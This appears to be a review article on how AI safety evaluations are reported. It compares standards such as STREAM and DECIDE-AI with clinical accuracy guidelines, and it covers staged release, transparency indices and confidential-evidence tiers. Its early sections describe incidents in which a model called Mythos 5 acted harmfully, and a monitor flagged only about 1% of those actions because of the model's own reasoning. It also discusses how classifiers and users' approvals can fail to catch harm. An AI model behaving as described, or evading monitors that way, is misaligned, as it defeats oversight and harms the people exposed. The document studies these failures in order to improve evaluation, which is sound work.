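| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | No |

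The 82% doesn't show that a better evaluation would have caught Mythos 5 in time, because Anthropic wrote the exercise after studying what Mythos 5 had done. This is like validating a prediction rule on the patients used to develop it. Two of the models from real incidents also scored as safer on the exercise than two that had none. That doesn't prove the exercise wrong, because whether a model appears in an incident depends on how often someone accidentally connects it to the internet. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester actively provokes bad behaviour, and says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use.

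#### Harm that the follow-up misses

The incidents also show how easily follow-up can overlook harm. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A later search of 481 million found no others as severe. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the events as not real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

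Missed harm makes an evaluation look better than it is. In the invented table of 100 models, if monitoring had detected only half of the harmful models that passed, the true number of such models would be eight instead of four, and the predictive value of a pass would be 90% instead of 95%.

### Staged release as an early live study

Developers often release a model in stages, which gives them a chance to find problems while few people are exposed. DECIDE-AI, the guideline for the equivalent stage in medicine, assumes that a professional can overrule the system, so some of its items need adapting.

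| DECIDE-AI concern | What a report on a staged release could state |
|---|---|
| User selection | Who received access at each stage, how the developer chose them, and who declined |
| Human factors | How often users check, correct or simply approve what the model does |
| Errors and harms | Counts of each, with the number of users and conversations and the method of detection |
| Changes during the study | The date and content of every change to the model, its instructions or its safeguards |

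**User selection.** Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This is a sensible precaution, but it selects the users least likely to misuse the model. A first stage without problems would show that the product works for vetted organisations, but would provide very little evidence about how criminals might use it in the second stage. A gap of a few days also leaves little time to investigate anything the first users report.

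**Human factors.** Anthropic's coding product has a mode that uses a classifier to block dangerous actions and asks the user whether to continue after three blocks in a row. In a retrospective test on the Mythos 5 incident, the classifier would have blocked 66% of the model's actions. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a model could carry out such an attack without the user's knowledge, but that depends on whether users read the question before answering. Users who have approved many harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, and only observation of real users would show how often this happens.

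**Errors and harms.** Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Case studies help other developers recognise the same tactics. To compare them with a pre-release evaluation, a reader would need the number of cases for each model and an estimate of how much each model was used. Twenty cases among millions of users would be a much lower rate of detected misuse than twenty in a small trial. A higher count could also reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

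Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model than between models. Some of the weekly variation may reflect changes in what people asked, but OpenAI also updated the models' instructions and made other adjustments during the study, and the weekly figures can't separate the effects of the two. If a developer opens a model to a million new users on Monday and tightens a safeguard on Wednesday, a fall in misuse on Friday could have several causes. A dated list of changes would at least let readers see which weeks they can compare.

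## Surveys of published reports and the dispute over checklists

Readers can allow for a threshold set late or a run that was dropped only if the evaluators report it. Researchers have counted how often evaluators disclose such details in model reports, academic papers and collections of benchmark results, and most of the counts are low. People disagree about whether checklists would fix this or would mainly make weak tests look respectable.

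### The criteria in STREAM

STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests in model reports, has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues started from an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, a member of the team. The three lead authors each drafted a version independently, merged the drafts, and revised the merged version after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

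| Group | Criteria | What the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test bears on, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
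| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and who the humans were, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have refuted it, likely near-term improvement, the time available to consider the results, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for an AI judge, so normally no more than 23 apply to a single test. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for full credit. For example, a developer gets half a point for reporting a confidence interval and a full point for also stating the number of runs. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer who leaves out the expert scores loses the credit even if the exam's makers published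 them elsewhere.

Like STARD, STREAM grades only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can comply with STREAM even if its tests are highly flawed, and they warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the reports met the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one test earned full credit. No report met the remaining seven criteria. The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and which results would have refuted the company's conclusion.

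The figure of 16 overstates how well any single test was reported, because it combines the best reporting on each criterion from any test in any of the reports. The best-reported test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. In the o3 report, the ProtocolQA exam met 11 of 20, but a set of long-form questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22. These companies were among the most open at the time. Some others had published no report on their leading model, or too little to grade.

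Two of the three researchers independently rated most of the tests and wrote down their reasons. Only one rated the Gemini report at first. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and invited the companies to object. The researchers don't report how often the raters agreed before the meeting, although STREAM has a criterion on agreement between human graders. All three helped write STREAM, so the trial can't show whether people new to it would give the same grades.

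Developers may have omitted the missing items because they did not think of them, or because they worried about helping attackers, leaking test questions into training data, or giving away commercially valuable methods. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the sensitive parts of a sample question, and that publishing one question leaks far less than publishing the whole test.

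Reporting on one of these items has since improved. In 2025, OpenAI kept its indicative thresholds internal, but its report on GPT-6 Astra published them, so readers can see which scores would have supported the opposite conclusion. This comparison is informal and is not a STREAM grading. Progress is uneven, as Mowshowitz's question about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows.

### STREAM beside STARD and QUADAS

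McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent for their standard, STREAM. They do not match STREAM to the accuracy tools, so the last column of this table is an extrapolation.

| Clinical concern | What a developer reports under STREAM | What a clinical reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of participants | The number of questions, and how evaluators chose them if they used part of a longer test | How well the questions represent the tasks an attacker faces |
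| Threshold | The scores that matter, and whether evaluators set them before the test | Little more |
| Index test | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | The date of the test |
| Reference standard | Who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it | Evidence that the score predicts real help with a weapon |
| Verification | Whether anyone validated the AI judge, on all the answers or only some, and a measure of agreement | How they picked the answers to check, and the number of errors in each direction |
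| Blinding | Whether human grading was blind | Whether an AI judge could tell which model wrote the answer |
| Exclusions | The treatment of ambiguous questions, and the extent of refusals | A count of all questions and runs from start to finish, including crashed and repeated runs |
| Sample size | The number of questions and runs | The intended number, and the reason for it |
| Registration | Whether evaluators registered in advance what would change their conclusion | A registered protocol for the whole evaluation |
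| Funding and roles | Graders' affiliations, and the developer's part in creating a shared test | Who paid the outside testers and who controlled publication |

STREAM covers elicitation and thresholds well, and these can determine whether a low score is reassuring. It also includes criteria that STARD and QUADAS lack, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether any of its members disagreed.

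Verification is the weakest part. A developer can earn full credit for validating an AI judge by reporting a rank correlation with human grades. If the judge marks every answer ten points too low, the correlation is still 1, but a model that should have scored above the danger threshold may fall below it. For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the two-by-two table that STARD requires would reveal errors in one direction. A developer that did no validation can also get full credit by briefly explaining why.

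Exclusions can matter just as much. In one example that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate excellent reporting, three graders mark each answer and discuss their differences, and the evaluators drop the 7% of answers on which the graders can't agree. If the model scored 47% on the rest, counting the dropped answers as wrong would lower the score to 44%, and counting them as right would raise it to 51%. The dropped answers could therefore decide whether the model reaches a 50% threshold. Readers can do this calculation because the example states the percentage dropped. STREAM has no criterion that would reveal a similar loss from crashed runs.

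### Papers, benchmarks and companies

Academic papers leave out basic details too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, coding, law, education and scientific reasoning. Of the about 4,800 papers they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. These papers mostly cover ordinary professional tasks, so the figures describe general research habits rather than safety evaluations.

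The test date matters because models improve quickly and companies update them under the same name. Testing an old or cheap model makes AI look weaker than it is, which would be falsely reassuring in a study of dangerous abilities. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, on an index of general capability. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, they had to estimate most of the test dates, and the median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score. The gap may be smaller in those papers because researchers who report dates also choose newer models, or because the estimated dates for the other papers are too late. The missing dates therefore leave the audit's main result uncertain by a factor of about three.

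An AI model from DeepSeek extracted the information from the papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor checked it mainly against other AI models because they couldn't afford enough human coders. The models may make the same mistakes, which is also a weakness of validating one AI judge with another. The share of papers with a test date is probably more reliable than the estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, because classifying those conclusions takes more interpretation.

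A smaller audit they cite covered 159 medical papers in leading journals. Nearly all (96.9%) named the model version, the easiest item to report, but only 50.9% gave the date and 49.1% the exact prompt. These gaps appeared even though leading journals may enforce better reporting.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, now in version 1.2. Its items include the exact model version, the test date, the reasoning setting and the tools. They argue that none of the clinical guidelines, including STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM, fits the most common kind of study, in which researchers give a released model a task and score the result. They would prefer to add these items to the clinical guidelines and use VERSIO-AI as a separate checklist only where no guideline applies. The test date would also be a useful addition to STREAM.

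Benchmark results have similar gaps. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of published results, finds that 78% omit at least one setup detail. The most common omissions are the limit on output length (77%) and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word (76%). If these are all shares of the same results, at least 75% lack both. Evaluators could close much of the gap by reporting these two details.

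Better reporting would help less with the faults that Yu and colleagues found in 210 safety benchmarks. They classed 81% as testing only for risks that people already understood, and just two benchmarks as testing for wholly unforeseen ones. They also found that 68% used single exchanges with a model. A developer could describe such a test perfectly and learn nothing about a failure that develops over a long conversation. Only 34% of the benchmarks specified what they did not cover; the omission in the rest is a reporting fault and easier to fix. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

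*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a separate survey that scores whole companies, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall comes from the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team raised the bar for several indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Adding companies can't explain that drop, but the changes to the indicators might.

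The spread of scores within 2025 is better evidence, because every company was scored on the same indicators. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, at around 75, 35 and 15 points. The highest scorers show that companies can disclose much more if they want to. A high total still might not help someone assessing a safety test, because the index also covers subjects such as economic impact. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a more relevant finding from the same index, that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

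### What fuller reports would achieve

The simplest argument for a checklist is that readers could compare reports. All three companies in the STREAM trial used a form of the virology exam, but they reported different details, and the answer format in the o3 report may have hidden that model's advantage over its predecessor. A common standard would make such choices easier to see. But companies would have to share one standard, and proposals are multiplying, as quality tools did in medicine. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) offers another format, a short summary built around reproducibility, accessibility and accountability.

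Readers of a full report can also catch plain mistakes. Yu and colleagues weight Claude 3 Haiku's failures by how common each kind of request is, and their table lists about 1.15% for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content. Recalculating from the refusal rates and frequencies in the same table gives about 0.15% and 0.90%, which reverses the order. Readers can see the error only because the paper includes these inputs. Anyone using the printed figures to set priorities would have started with the wrong category.

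Many improvements would take little effort. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could copy the number of questions or the expert scores from the paper that introduced the exam. Each of the three reports also contained useful details that the other two lacked, so the companies could learn from one another.

Still, small reporting tasks add up when a team is close to a release date. In a report with ten tests, a developer might have to address up to 185 criteria, with up to 18 for each test and five for the report as a whole. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge the commercial pressure. They provide a template, allow developers to state shared details once, and suggest that outside evaluators write up the parts they know best. They also argue that a clear list could save time, which is plausible for a company's second report but less so for its first. A company that has no time to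 write down how it ran a test probably has too little time to interpret the result.

#### Box-ticking and invalid tests

A developer that wants a good grade on a checklist can write whatever sentences earn credit. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. If a checklist only required a report to mention uncertainty, nearly every benchmark would pass and readers would learn very little.

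McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, which are harder to answer with empty phrases. For example, they ask about the question writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how the test was developed. But some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, such as when graders disagreed in an important way, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has skipped one of these.

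A test can also be invalid even if the developer answers every checklist question honestly. An exam may test the wrong laboratory techniques however well the developer describes it, and a high transparency grade might lead a hurried reader to trust it more. Defenders of STREAM can reply that a full description lets experts expose the problem, which is true if experts read the report and the flaw is visible on paper. Medicine gives some reason for doubt, since reviewers learned to rate the quality of studies but seldom used the ratings in their conclusions.

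STREAM has no companion tool for judging bias like the one STARD has in QUADAS. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, helps outside evaluators run existing automated tests. Such advice may improve the tests, but it doesn't give readers a way to rate a completed test.

### Evidence that stays closed

Publishing some details of an evaluation could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) reflects early thinking among the industry body's member companies about which results of AI-biology tests to publish. It proposes publishing the research question, the results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. In-depth methods and fully specified threat models would be shared only within trusted networks, and specific model vulnerabilities and private datasets would be withheld.

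This conflicts with STREAM, because readers need in-depth methods to judge elicitation. A list of the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards could be dangerous, but the number of runs or the judge's error rate would be almost useless to an attacker. The danger therefore justifies withholding particular details but not whole methods sections. The case for commercial secrecy is harder for outsiders to assess, because only the company knows what a competitor could learn from its methods.

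Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive information from its report and still receive credit if it gives the information to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party provides a statement for the report. A statement that assesses the information, such as "We reviewed the prompts and consider them as strong as a skilled attacker's", is more useful to readers than one that only confirms a document exists, such as "We received the elicitation details". STREAM could distinguish more strictly between these two kinds of statement.

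The outside party also has to be competent and independent. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, publishes the principles it follows in every assessment, which helps readers judge it as a tester. The principles build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But SecureBio also makes the virology exam, so another organisation would be better placed to vouch for the exam.

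*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much more than statements about single tests. It argues that public transparency can't be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would examine internal records, interview staff and verify a company's claims. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from the best current practice up to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company, and says the top two aren't yet feasible. It also warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", so moving from checklists to auditors doesn't remove that risk.

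#### Weaker claims for hidden evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that would let researchers keep evidence secret but require them to claim less. Authors would list every safety claim about a frontier model, state which version they tested and under what conditions, and assign each claim to a tier.

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
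|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, using the published prompts, code and scoring rules | Full ordinary support for a conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the team | Context only, and never a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

They illustrate this with an invented model. The claim that new training raised its refusal rate from 71% to 94% on a public set of requests is in the public tier. The claim that it stays below a threshold for help with weapons depends on secret prompts, so a panel reviews them. No outsider can check the claim that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation of incidents, so it may appear only as background.

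This gives authors a reason to disclose without forcing them to publish anything dangerous. It also addresses what Vishwarupe and colleagues call "evidential inversion", in which the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Authors might put claims in a more confidential tier than necessary, so reviewers could challenge the choice.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give two answers to the possible objection that companies would stop submitting papers. The first is that companies value peer review. The second is that readers learn something about a claim when a company cannot show its evidence even in confidence. The second answer is stronger because companies can publish model reports without going through a conference, and most claims about whether a model is safe to release appear in those reports.

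Capacity is another obstacle. The confidential panel would have five to seven members, who could not review work by anyone they had collaborated with in the past five years. Its pilot would handle at most five papers per conference cycle, which is enough to test whether the method works but far too few for a field in which developers release models every few weeks.

Under the restricted tier, the results of a weapons-help test could never support a release, however reassuring, if the test is too dangerous for even a confidential panel to see. This should be rare, because governments already review classified research. When it does happen, a weaker claim seems right, since the reader has only the developer's word. Readers could apply the same rule to model reports now, though this extends the proposal beyond conference papers. If a developer cites an unpublished test that no outsider has checked,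 readers can treat the result as background and see whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion.

### Legal duties

Some disclosure is now mandatory. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Vishwarupe and colleagues put the computing threshold for that category at 10²⁵ training operations and the threshold in California's SB 53 at 10²⁶.

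SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, along with the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would threaten public safety if published, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A summary could meet these requirements and still omit the number of runs, the judge's error rates and most of the other details in STREAM.

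Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a model report to the EU's AI Office before release. The office may therefore see evidence that the public doesn't, much as in the controlled tier of the NeurIPS proposal.

The US Congress may add national rules. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 whose full title includes independent evaluation and reporting. The paper also cites an October Reuters story about a dispute over how much of the independent reviews to make public. A legal duty to hire outside reviewers would not settle that question unless the law also specified what the reviewers must publish.

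A model report also usually appears only when a model is released or announced, although the company's staff may have been using the model for weeks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. IAPS, which published the paper, presents it as a single reporting standard for internal use under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. If a model can break into computer systems, a report on release day comes too late to help outsiders assess the risk during the weeks of internal use.
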